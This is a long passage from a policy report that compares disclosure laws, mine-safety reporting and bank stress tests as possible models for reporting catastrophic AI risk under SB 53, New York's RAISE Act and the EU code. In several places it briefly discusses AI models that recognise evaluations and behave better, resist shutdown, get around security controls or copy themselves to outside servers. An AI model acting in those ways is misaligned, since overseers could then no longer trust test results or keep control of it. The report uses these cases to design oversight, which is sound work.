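| Britain, 2013 | A listed company's total greenhouse gas emissions | Listed companies in other EU countries | Emissions about 8% lower |
| US, figures public from 2012 | Each large facility's emissions, by gas and source | Canadian facilities, which already reported | Emissions 7.9% lower |
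| France, 2016 | The carbon footprint and climate risks of an investor's portfolio | French banks, and financial institutions elsewhere in the euro area | Fossil fuel holdings 39% lower |
| US, 2010 | Safety violations and accidents at a company's mines | Mines whose owners do not report to the SEC | Citations about 11% lower, injuries 13% lower |

### Old figures in a more visible place

Two of these laws gave the public almost no new information. British companies' plants already reported their emissions to a public European register as part of the EU's emissions trading system. Anyone could have worked out which plants a company owned and added up their emissions. The 2013 rule required the company to publish that total in its annual report. Emissions from the 24 British companies in the study still fell, though more than two-thirds of these companies were also giving emissions figures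 voluntarily to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that surveys companies.

US mine owners already reported safety problems to the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which published them on its website. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made owners that report to the SEC repeat this information in their quarterly and annual filings, and file a separate notice whenever inspectors ordered miners out of immediate danger. Christensen's team calls such filings "the billboards of the financial community". When a company reported a problem in one of these notices as well as on the website, the typical share price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse than when the problem appeared only on the website. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings more than twice as much after a danger order.

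These two studies isolate the effect of visibility well because the underlying figures were available both before and after the law. They suggest an inexpensive reform for AI. Developers already publish some safety test results in long technical documents that few shareholders are likely to read, and a law could require them to include the most important results in their annual reports.

The mining rule also took away companies' usual discretion to decide what is material. SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* covers specified violations, orders and citations, whether or not an investor would care about them. An article in the trade magazine Coal People objected to this loss of discretion, and to operators having to disclose citations that MSHA later reduced or withdrew. The complaint about citations is reasonable, since a company may have to publish an accusation that turns out to be wrong. But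 the rule also prevents a company's lawyers from leaving out an unsafe tunnel because the mine is a small part of the business.

### Comparison with competitors

The US greenhouse gas programme did produce new information. In 2010 it covered more than 6,200 facilities, which emitted about half of the country's greenhouse gases. They began measuring that year, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not publish the first figures until January 2012.

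This delay allowed Tomar to separate the effect of measuring emissions from the effect of publishing them. Emissions showed no clear fall while facilities were measuring them and reporting privately to the EPA, but fell after publication. However, Tomar had to estimate the earlier emissions from records of carbon monoxide. The resulting estimate of private reporting's effect ranges from a 3% fall to an 11% rise, so a small benefit is still possible.

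Publication seems to have worked by letting managers compare their facilities with competitors'. In 2012, a manager could look up a rival's emissions for 2010 but not yet for 2011. Tomar found that facilities whose 2010 figures compared poorly with those of local competitors made larger cuts in 2012, while the more recent 2011 figures did not predict the cuts. This suggests that managers were using the published data.

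The spread of emissions within each industry also narrowed by 20% to 31%. Facilities whose owners often looked up competitors' financial filings cut emissions by about 7 points more than others, though only about 60% of the company identifications in the larger dataset behind this result were correct.

The figures were detailed enough for an engineer to use. Facilities often had to report on individual boilers and furnaces, so a cement manufacturer could see how a competitor was burning less fuel. No facility in the study published only a single total, so Tomar could not test whether the detail was essential. The British companies, though, reported only totals and cut their emissions by about as much.

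Facts posted on MSHA's website influenced investors less than the same facts in a securities filing, while competitors apparently made good use of the EPA's database. An engineer at a rival plant knows what to look for in such public databases, but a fund manager may not know they exist.

### Units, checks and readers

France let investors choose their own methods for measuring climate risk and skip a reporting item if they explained why. Mésonnier and Nguyen cite an official review in which only half of the 48 largest institutions published at least some information on every required point. Yet French insurers, pension funds and fund managers cut their fossil fuel holdings by 39% relative to the comparison group, or about €28 billion.

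Reporting can therefore change behaviour without a standard unit. Selling shares in a coal company would improve an investor's result under any method the investor chose. Letting AI developers choose their own measure would be riskier, because a developer could choose one that improved without the model becoming any safer. None of the four studies compares a standardised version of a law with a looser one, so they cannot show how much a common unit adds.

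They cannot isolate the effect of outside verification either. Accredited outsiders checked the British plants' emissions and government inspectors issue mine citations, but US facilities certified their own emissions reports. The EPA ran electronic checks and could impose fines of up to $37,500 a day, but it had taken no enforcement action over the programme by the time Tomar wrote. Emissions fell by about 8% in both countries, which could mean that verification makes little difference, or that some of the reported US fall did not happen. Tomar thinks widespread cheating is unlikely because the facilities' separate reports on other pollutants show a similar pattern.

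Estimates of a single law's effect can vary with the data used. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated that the British rule cut emissions by about 16%, twice as much as Downar and colleagues found. According to Downar and colleagues, the larger estimate relies on voluntary reports and outside estimates, while theirs uses verified figures. The lower estimate is probably safer to rely on.

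The studies also differ on whose reaction companies feared. Investors responded to the mine notices, but Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the public on US industrial facilities. The facilities' cuts were about 5 points larger in states whose senators supported climate legislation, which suggests that companies were trying to avoid new laws. Yang, Muller and Liang found larger cuts at US power plants owned by listed companies, which they think is consistent with shareholder pressure.

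### Emissions that moved

A company can improve a reported figure by moving the problem somewhere the rule does not cover. Yang and colleagues looked for this at power plants, which Tomar had left out. NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), which summarises an early version of their study, reports that emissions fell by more than 7% at large plants that had to disclose them but rose by at least 25% at some small, exempt plants. There was no overall reduction when each company's plants were counted together.

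This kind of shifting can also mislead researchers. If they use exempt plants as the comparison group, every tonne that moves makes the covered plants look better and the exempt ones look worse, so the law appears to have achieved more than it did.

Tomar found little sign of shifting among factories, and the cuts were largest in industries such as cement, where production is hard to move abroad. But Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues studied whole companies in the same US programme. These companies improved their carbon intensity, or emissions relative to the size of the business, but they did not reduce their total emissions, which determine the effect on the climate, more than other companies did.

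In Britain, companies may have moved some emissions to their suppliers. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* finds that companies' own emissions fell after the 2013 disclosure rule while estimated emissions in their supply chains rose, though the estimates are rough. The study cites a survey in which emissions from companies' suppliers and customers were on average 11.4 times as large as those the British rule covered. A small percentage increase in supplier and customer emissions could therefore cancel out the reduction in companies' own emissions.

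The plants in Downar's study also shared a European limit on total emissions. A British company that polluted less could sell its spare permits to a factory in Spain, which could then pollute more.

The French result has a similar weakness. When an insurer sells shares in an oil company, another investor buys them. Mésonnier and Nguyen report that fossil fuel holdings across all euro area financial institutions grew from €377 billion in late 2013 to €488 billion in September 2019. French investors mostly sold shares rather than bonds, and selling existing shares does not directly take money from the company. Their portfolios became cleaner, but the study does not show that oil consumption fell.

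### Rival explanations and fading effects

The British companies' emissions fell relative to those of other European companies for about two years, and then the two groups converged again. The British companies may have run out of easy savings, or the other European companies may have caught up. The estimated fall also depends on the period studied, because the two groups' emissions had not moved together earlier than three years before the rule. Using a shorter period, Downar and colleagues estimate a fall of between about 5% and 10%.

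Cheap gas from fracking could explain part of the US fall, since burning gas releases less carbon dioxide than burning oil. Tomar accounted for regional gas prices and used Canadian facilities as a comparison, partly because the two countries' energy markets are closely connected. Cheap gas could still explain some of the fall if American factories found it easier to switch fuels than Canadian ones did. In France, the law came into force weeks after the Paris climate conference, which may have embarrassed French investors into selling. The comparison with French banks helps to rule this out, but insurers and pension funds may have felt more public pressure than banks did.

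The mining rule followed an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia in April 2010, which killed 29 people. Mines become safer after disasters even without new reporting rules. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* finds that accident rates at other mines in the same state fall by 18% to 80% in the second year after a disaster. Christensen's comparison with other owners largely separates the rule's effect from the explosion's, unless companies that report to the SEC reacted more strongly to the explosion.

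A mine owner could also have lowered its injury figures by underreporting injuries. Underreporting is a less likely explanation for the fall in citations, because government inspectors write them. Injuries and citations fell by similar amounts, which makes the safety improvement more believable. The improvement reduced the mines' productivity by about 0.9%.

Krueger, Sautner and colleagues (2021) studied mandatory environmental, social and governance reporting around the world and found that harmful incidents became less likely after it began. Overall, there is good evidence that reporting laws change company behaviour, but much weaker evidence that they reduce total harm.

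### Repeals, delays and court cases

These laws are also easy to weaken. In September 2025 the EPA proposed ending the US greenhouse gas reporting programme for most industries and suspending it for most of the oil and gas industry until 2034. Managers would then lose the figures that let them compare their facilities with competitors'.

In March 2024, the SEC adopted a climate rule that would have required some large companies to report their emissions in their securities filings, where mine-safety records had been so effective. Companies would have reported emissions only if they judged them material, a choice that mine owners no longer had about their safety records. The SEC suspended the rule the following month because of lawsuits and stopped defending it in court in March 2025.

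In February 2026, the EU narrowed its reporting directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. France was already revising its investor rule in 2021, after three years of results that *Taking climate-related disclosure to the next level* (Hilke, Hubert et al., 2021) describes as mixed.

California passed two climate reporting laws in 2023. One requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their emissions, and the state's air regulator set August 2026 as the first deadline. The other requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to describe their financial risks from climate change, much as the TCFD recommended. Business groups challenged both laws as violations of free speech. In November 2025 a federal appeals court blocked the risk law while the case continued, but not the emissions law.

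The court did not explain the difference, so this is only weak evidence that rules requiring companies to report numbers hold up better in court than rules requiring narratives. But a company can more plausibly object to describing a risk it does not believe in than to reporting how much fuel it burned. US lawmakers who want AI developers to report on catastrophic risk may face the same objection.

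The mine-safety rule has lasted since 2010. Congress wrote it into a statute, so the SEC cannot repeal it alone. It also requires little beyond what mine owners already have to report to another agency.

### What AI developers could count

Emissions and safety violations happen often enough for yearly counts to be useful. MSHA's *By the Numbers FY 1978-2025* lists 45,635 citations and orders at US coal mines in 2019 alone. An AI developer that had to report its number of catastrophes would report zero every year, however dangerous its models were. A useful law would have to make developers report something that happens before a catastrophe.

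Even in mining, common accidents are a poor guide to deadly ones. MSHA's *At A Glance Data FY 1978-2025* shows that the injury rate at coal mines stayed between 2.73 and 2.94 per 200,000 hours worked each year from 2019 to 2025, while annual deaths ranged from 3 to 15. From 2020 to 2021, the injury rate rose by about 1% and deaths rose from 3 to 12. Death counts this small can jump by chance, but someone watching only the injury rate would have had no warning of the increase. Explosions usually have different causes from broken wrists, and an AI system escaping human control might likewise have little in common with a chatbot insulting a customer.

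The best candidates for reporting are therefore events and measurements that resemble the feared catastrophe. But a developer could improve the reported number for any of them without improving safety.

| Precursor | Example | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | A model helps someone carry out a cyberattack | Define harm narrowly, or blame the user |
| Near misses | A model gets around a security control before staff stop it | Monitor less, so that fewer come to light |
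| Evaluation results | The share of tests in which a model resists being shut down | Choose easy tests, or train the model to pass them |
| Computing power | The number of calculations used to train a model | Split the training between projects, or leave some stages out |

Some laws already require developers to report serious incidents, which victims can sometimes confirm. But if a model causes harm through thousands of users, the developer may never hear about most of it, and a law that punishes high incident counts gives the developer a reason not to look for it.

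Regulators can learn more about loss of control from near misses, which should be more common than disasters. But a raw count rewards developers for checking less. Suppose one developer checks all of its models' activity and finds 50 near misses, while another checks a random 1% and finds 5. The second developer reports fewer but probably has about 500. A law could require developers to report how much activity they checked alongside the number of near misses, much as MSHA reports injuries per hour worked. Mining also has inspectors who look for violations themselves, so a mine owner cannot lower its citation count by not looking for them. An AI reporting law would probably need similar inspections.

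Evaluation results have the advantage of being available before a model is released. As with the US emissions figures, developers could compare results and learn from whoever did best. But the results are comparable only if everyone runs the same tests under the same conditions. A developer could give the model too little time to finish a dangerous task, or test a weaker version than the one it sells. Even an honest developer could publish a misleading figure, because models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better than they otherwise would. Outside testers with full access could prevent much of the cheating, but models might still recognise their tests.

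Computing power is the closest equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide, because it has a standard unit and depends less on judgement, but it is a poor measure of danger. The same amount of computing can produce a harmless model or a dangerous one, and developers keep finding ways to build stronger models with less. If the law applied only above a certain amount of training, developers could stay just below it and have the finished model do more computing each time someone used it. Power companies similarly made more use of plants too small to have to report.

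Publishing computing totals could also backfire. US factories used their competitors' figures to learn how to pollute less, but AI developers might use their competitors' totals to learn how much more they need to spend to catch up. The same would be true of publishing capability test results. A law could avoid this by requiring developers to report such figures privately to a regulator, but Tomar found no clear benefit from private reporting among the US factories.

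It would also be hard to tell whether such a law was working. Downar and colleagues studied only 24 affected British companies, but they could compare them with about 100 others and use emissions data that outsiders had verified. There are only a few frontier developers, and a law covering all of them would leave no similar companies to compare them with. If reported near misses fell by 10%, researchers might not be able to tell whether the models had become safer, the developers had stopped looking, or the number had fallen by chance.

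## Stress tests for banks and insurers

Financial crises are too rare for bank supervisors to rely on counting them, as mine inspectors can with the thousands of faults they find each year. Bank and insurance supervisors instead suppose that a rare, severe loss has happened and require each company to show that it could still pay what it owes. To do that, the company needs capital, meaning assets worth more than its debts.

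### A one-in-200-year loss

The EU's insurance law, Solvency II, requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. The rule, set out in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, expresses this as 99.5% confidence over one year. (EIOPA is the EU's insurance authority.)

Suppose an insurer simulates 10,000 versions of next year, each with different storms, share prices and claims. In 50 of them, or 0.5%, it loses more than €400 million, so it must hold at least that much. Many insurers use a standard formula instead of their own simulations, but the target is the same.

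The law also sets a second, lower capital level. Skadden's *The Standard Formula* (2024) quotes the term "ladder of intervention" for what happens between the two levels. An insurer that falls below the first level must give its supervisor a recovery plan, and one that falls below the second can lose its licence. No outside body enforces a company's risk appetite in this way.

However, the requirement doesn't depend on how bad the worst 50 years are. They could cost €500 million or €500 billion each, and the insurer would still need €400 million. The AI catastrophe in the invented risk register had a yearly chance of 0.5%, exactly on this boundary. If its chance were 0.4%, making it a thousand times more expensive would not raise the requirement.

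The rule also covers only "quantifiable risks", and an insurer could reasonably argue that nobody can quantify an AI catastrophe. The rule's operational risk category excludes losses from strategic decisions, and adopting AI too late would probably count as one. So the rule may miss an AI catastrophe, but it doesn't push insurers to adopt AI faster.

### A scenario that the supervisor chooses

In a supervisory stress test, the authority decides what goes wrong. US supervisors ran the best-known one in early 2009, during the financial crisis, on the country's 19 largest bank holding companies. The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) describes the procedure. The supervisors wrote two scenarios for the next two years, one following the consensus forecast and one with a deeper recession, and gave the banks typical loss rates for each kind of loan. The banks estimated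 their own losses, and the supervisors checked and changed the estimates. A bank passed if, after the deeper recession, it would still have common equity (the money that ordinary shareholders stand to lose first) above 4% of its risk-weighted assets and a broader measure of capital above 6%. Risk-weighted assets are a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones.

To see how this can change a decision, suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $7 billion of common equity. Its managers put the yearly chance of a national house price crash at 0.8%. On the matrix from the invented register, the crash scores 1 x 5 = 5, the same as the AI catastrophe. The managers write "monitor" in the response column and plan to pay shareholders a $1 billion dividend. The supervisor then chooses the crash as its stress test scenario.

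| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Common equity today | $7.0 billion |
| Losses on 9% of $60 billion of loans | −$5.4 billion |
| Earnings before those losses | +$2.0 billion |
| Common equity after the crash | $3.6 billion |
| Pass mark, 4% of $100 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Shortfall | $0.4 billion |

The bank has to cancel the dividend and raise another $400 million. The calculation doesn't include the probability of the crash, so a manager who thinks a crash is ten times less likely gets the same shortfall and can't save the dividend by disputing the odds. The supervisor now decides which unlikely events matter, a decision the managers used to make.

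### Working back from failure

A reverse stress test starts by assuming that the company has failed. Managers define failure, for instance as a bank being unable to repay its depositors, and look for combinations of events that could cause it, such as a fraud that becomes public in the week a large borrower defaults. Then they judge which combinations are plausible enough to act on. British regulators have required banks and large insurers to do this since 2010. The method helps with dangers for which nobody has written a scenario, because managers work backward from the failure to its possible causes.

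The consulting firm McKinsey recommends a looser version, which it calls a premortem, in *The disaster you could have stopped*, published during the COVID-19 pandemic. It advises managers to invite the experts who have been warning about a danger. It also suggests ranking rare disasters by impact and by how certain managers are about that impact, instead of by likelihood.

A premortem, which starts by assuming failure, would move an AI catastrophe up from the bottom of the risk register. But McKinsey means the company's failure, and it tells managers to consider missed opportunities in the same exercise because missing a big one can be as fatal as ignoring a risk. A company could therefore hold a premortem about AI and come away with a plan to adopt it faster. The exercise would reliably lead an AI developer to consider catastrophe only if the developer defined failure as harm to other people.

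### What the 2009 test achieved

At the end of 2008, all 19 banks had more capital than the rules required, many by a wide margin. But in the test's deeper recession, the banks could lose about $600 billion in two years, with loan losses of 9.1%, higher than the peak in the 1930s. Ten of the 19 needed more common equity. Their shortfall was $185 billion measured from the end of 2008, but asset sales, other deals and good earnings had reduced it to $75 billion by the time supervisors published the results in May.

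The ten banks had six months to fill the gap. The Federal Reserve (2009) announced that nine had done so by November, and that common equity at the ten had risen by more than $77 billion. The tenth, a car lender called GMAC, turned to the government for the rest.

The test therefore changed what banks did, unlike most of the climate reports. It is harder to tell whether it prevented failures, because all of the largest banks took part and there was no comparison group. The Treasury had also offered capital to banks that could not raise it privately, and that offer may have calmed investors as much as the test did.

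### Tests that missed the danger

Banks had run their own stress tests before the crisis. Haldane (2009), in *Why banks failed the stress test*, recalled a meeting where officials from the Bank of England, his employer, asked banks why their scenarios were so mild. One banker replied that staff had no incentive to run severe ones, because in a real crisis they would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway. An AI developer's staff might reason similarly about a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company whatever they did.

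This is a good argument for letting an authority choose the scenario, but authorities can be complacent too. A US housing regulator, OFHEO, used a stress test to set capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guaranteed a large share of American mortgages. The government had to take control of both in September 2008. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, call the test a "spectacular failure". They found that OFHEO never updated its model of ordinary 30-year mortgages while the capital rule was in force, and that it assumed too small a fall in house prices. Each mistake led it to underestimate losses by a lot.

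An AI regulator could easily repeat the first mistake, because a scenario based on what AI models can do might be out of date in six months, whereas American mortgages changed over several years.

*Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2013) explains that OFHEO had also published its test in full. Publication lets outsiders find errors, but it also lets a company buy assets whose risk the formula understates. Even a partly secret test can become predictable. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found that banks' projected losses in the 2013 US test were almost perfectly correlated with those in the 2014 test. A bank could therefore have guessed its result and adjusted its lending, though the correlation does not prove that any bank did. The Federal Reserve long kept some details of its models from banks, partly to prevent such adjustments,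 but in October 2025 it proposed publishing them.

### Climate tests without a penalty

Central banks have since applied stress tests to climate change. The Bank of England began one in 2021, the European Central Bank held one in 2022 and the Federal Reserve ran a pilot with six banks in 2023. Banks had to work out, for example, what floods or a sudden carbon tax would do to their loans. But none of these exercises directly changed how much capital a bank had to hold.

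There were decent reasons for this. Some scenarios covered 30 years, far longer than most business loans last, and many banks did not know basic facts such as the energy efficiency of the houses they had lent against. The tests pushed banks to collect such data. But unlike the ten American banks in 2009, a bank with a terrible result did not have to cancel a dividend or meet a deadline.

Anyone who wanted to keep an AI stress test free of consequences could give the same reasons with more justification, because the models are untested and the data barely exist. A first round without penalties would be sensible, but the climate tests suggest that later rounds might not have penalties either.

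### Writing catastrophes and pricing them separately

A stress test is only as good as its scenarios, and there is no history of AI catastrophes to base them on. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, first released November 2025) proposes that one group should invent detailed catastrophes and another should estimate their probability and cost.

The idea comes from terrorism insurance. The US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb in Atlanta spreads radioactive caesium over part of the city at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The Treasury specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, so an insurer can look up which of its customers are inside the contaminated area.

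For AI, an agency would run the process. It could be a government body, an insurer or a non-profit. The steps are:

1. The agency writes one detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. A group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely the story is over a given period, and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch for real disasters and update their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined events into one figure for the risk.
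5. It publishes the story and the revised estimates.
6. It writes a new story, and the process repeats.

The mathematical model behind this divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. Each story moves an event from the third group to the second. Catastrophes of each type occur at random, with an average rate and an average amount of damage. The agency uses these figures to calculate the expected yearly loss for each type it knows about, then adds up the results.

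An analyst who relies on experience will notice only some of the imagined catastrophes. Suppose one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $500 billion, so its expected loss is $500 million a year. If the analyst has a 20% chance of noticing it, the average estimate will be $100 million, which is $400 million too low. Carpenter and colleagues show that this gap adds up across every type of risk and is largest in the early rounds, before the analyst has had time to learn. They would keep writing stories as long as they expected the next one to be worth more than it cost.

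The result depends heavily on the basic model's assumption that underwriters' errors about damage average out to zero. Under that assumption, more stories always bring the total closer to the truth. Nobody can check the assumption for events that have not happened. If underwriters consistently exaggerated, each new story would make the estimate worse.

Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to guard against that. Someone who has spent weeks inventing a disaster may come to believe in it, while an underwriter who had no part in the writing is free to call it nearly impossible. The detail also helps, because an underwriter can ask whether each step would work. But detail can mislead too, because psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail makes the story less likely.

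In most companies, the managers who describe a risk also score it, and they may want the product released. Even a rough separation of the two jobs would remove that conflict of interest. A good scenario also shows where somebody could have stopped the disaster, which may be more useful than an estimate of its cost. In a scenario about an AI-designed nerve agent, for example, the early warning is a suspicious request to the model, and the authorities could respond by checking laboratories for the ingredients.

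Carpenter and colleagues list several limits. Their model treats catastrophes as independent, but one attack may inspire others, and a failed power grid can bring down the banks. Writers may prefer dramatic or familiar stories. Terrorists could learn from the published stories, and so could an AI system acting against its developers, which might choose something nobody had imagined. Some stories may therefore have to stay secret, which conflicts with the fifth step. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that a horrifying story is not enough to justify the strictest possible regulation.

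### How insurers treated AI losses

The proposal relies on underwriters to price catastrophes, but in 2025 and 2026 many insurers were trying to avoid covering even ordinary AI losses. Most business policies did not mention AI, so they probably covered it by default. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from a general liability policy if they arise from generative AI (Carrier Management, 2026). The definition of generative AI covers any trained system that can create "content or responses" (Independent Agent, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion, for "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

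*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an April news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage. More than 60 insurers filed such requests in 2026.

Insurers with permission to exclude AI risks may not use it, though. AIG obtained permission but said it had no plans to exclude them, and in July Verisk's head of liability did not know how many insurers had adopted the new wording. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August. A month later, most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Some insurers, including several in Britain, instead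 covered AI explicitly, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. CSIS puts the limit on such specialist cover at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

Insurers have sensible reasons to be wary of AI. They can pay for one burnt warehouse because their other customers' warehouses don't burn at the same time. But thousands of companies use the same few AI models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers also cannot see how their customers use AI. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, found that generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of insurability, including those for the largest possible loss and for how much the insurer can find out.

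An exclusion protects the insurer but does nothing directly for the public. It may make a company more careful if the company can afford to pay for its own mistakes, but it also removes an outsider who could have demanded precautions. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that insurers should cover AI only for customers who manage it well, as they already do with cybersecurity. The article also notes that insurers can make things worse. Before 2008, their guarantees made complicated mortgage investments look safer than they were.

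CSIS wants much the same, along with a national database of AI incidents, independent inspectors and eventually a government guarantee for the largest losses. These could all make AI safer, but CSIS mainly objects that exclusions will slow adoption, and it hopes insurance will speed adoption up instead of being "an accidental brake". Insurers had signalled that they could not measure a danger, and CSIS presents this largely as a threat to American competitiveness. That is close to the reframing in corporate documents, although CSIS is not a company and most of the losses it discusses come from lawsuits, not mass deaths.

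### Losses that no reserve can cover

Capital requirements are useful for losses that a company can survive. Solvency II requires insurers to calculate their capital on the assumption that they will stay in business. The largest potential AI losses are far greater than a company could survive. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, which is 0.003% of the $10 trillion catastrophe in the invented register. Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic incident might cost more than the whole insurance industry could pay. Requiring a developer to hold $10 trillion of capital would amount to a ban on development.

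Governments have helped insure risks that private insurers could not cover alone. The US has backed insurance for nuclear power since 1957 and for terrorism since 2002, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, wants compulsory liability insurance for AI developers, modeled on nuclear insurance. A rich government could perhaps spread a $10 trillion loss over several decades. But insurance works by moving a loss from the people who suffer it to others who can bear it more easily, and a global catastrophe may leave nobody able to bear it. Compensation is also useless unless there are survivors to receive it and an economy that still produces what they want to buy.

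Capital can still help with smaller AI disasters. A bank supervisor could tell every bank to assume that a widely used AI model had given wrong answers for a month, or that its developer had to switch it off overnight. Banks could estimate the resulting losses and hold capital against them, much as they do for a recession.

The prescribed scenario and the penalty for failing are the parts of a stress test that are useful for a catastrophe, but passing has to depend on preventing the catastrophe instead of on having enough money. A developer could already check whether it would catch a model copying itself to an outside server. An authority could put every frontier developer through that emergency in a live exercise on a holiday weekend and require any that failed to fix the problem before its next release.

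The authority would have trouble deciding how severe to make the test. In 2009 the Federal Reserve could compare its assumed loan losses with bank records going back to 1920. OFHEO had decades of mortgage data and still chose a scenario that was too mild. An AI authority would have only a few near misses and hypothetical scenarios to work from. A developer that passed would have shown only that it could handle the emergency the authority had thought of.

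## Laws that require AI developers to report catastrophic risk

The first laws on catastrophic AI risk specify whose losses count, but they mostly let developers choose the scenarios to test and the standard for passing. In bank stress tests, supervisors set both.

California and New York have passed the main US laws that require AI developers to report catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text copies much of SB 53.

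In Europe, the AI Act binds developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) gives them a way to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must still obey the Act and prove it in some other way. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty.

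Both state laws apply to anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to large developers, those whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The EU code has no revenue test, though smaller companies can file less detailed reports.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California and New York define catastrophic risk in the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

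- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the words "single incident" may exclude harm that builds up slowly. For example, a million separate thefts of $2,000 each would total $2 billion but might not count.

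For companies used to ERM, the biggest change is a sentence near the end of each law that excludes falls in the value of a company's shares. In the California Legislature's wording, such a fall "does not count as damage to or loss of property". Under SB 53, a scandal that cut a developer's market value by $50 billion but hurt nobody else would not be a catastrophe. A cyberattack run by the developer's model that destroyed $2 billion of hospital equipment would be one, even if the developer's shares rose the next day. The test for risk factors in a securities filing could give the opposite answer in both cases.

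SB 53 counts deaths and property losses, so it does not cap the loss at the company's equity as the invented risk register does. Late adoption cannot qualify as a catastrophic risk under the law, however high its score, because losing business to faster rivals hurts only the company. A high score for late adoption can therefore no longer push the catastrophe down the list, though executives will still consider their rivals when they decide whether to release a model.

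The EU defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale, with no minimum number of casualties. The impact can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and materials. A company that signs must therefore assess loss of control even if its managers think it is unlikely.

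Fifty-one deaths is a much lower threshold than the million used in Saeri and colleagues' survey. A low threshold makes the law easier to apply, because developers can imagine an accident of that size and test for ways it could happen. But it also puts an accident on the scale of a bad train crash in the same category as human extinction, and neither state requires developers to distinguish between them. The top band of the risk matrix also grouped together harms of very different severity.

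Governments, like COSO, evidently want more AI, but neither the code nor SB 53 offers adoption as the response to a catastrophic risk. The code's first sentence lists promoting the "uptake of human-centric and trustworthy" AI among its objectives, and SB 53 sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster for AI development. The code's responses to catastrophic risk include adding safeguards, limiting who can use a model, and withdrawing it.

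### What the public can read

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Safety framework, and a report on each new model with a summary of its risk assessments | The same, with a framework that goes into detail | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| Sent only to the authority | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The same | Full framework, full model reports and incident reports |
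| Internal use | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the authority accepts | Lighter tests throughout development, full assessment before release |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
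| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on critical safety risks | No provision | Not retaliating is one listed sign of a healthy risk culture |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of yearly sales, under the AI Act |

The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, gets far more information than an American reader does. A model report must justify releasing the model and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include every relevant test result, with at least five examples of what the model did in each test. The examples must be chosen at random, which makes it harder for a developer to show only the reassuring ones. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on sale. Developers must update it at least every six months for their most capable models, unless little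 has changed or a stronger model is about to replace them.

Some of this material could help people cause harm if it were published, such as a transcript in which a model explains how to culture a virus or a list of ways to get past the model's safeguards. The American laws let developers remove such material, along with trade secrets, but require them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and to keep the original for five years.

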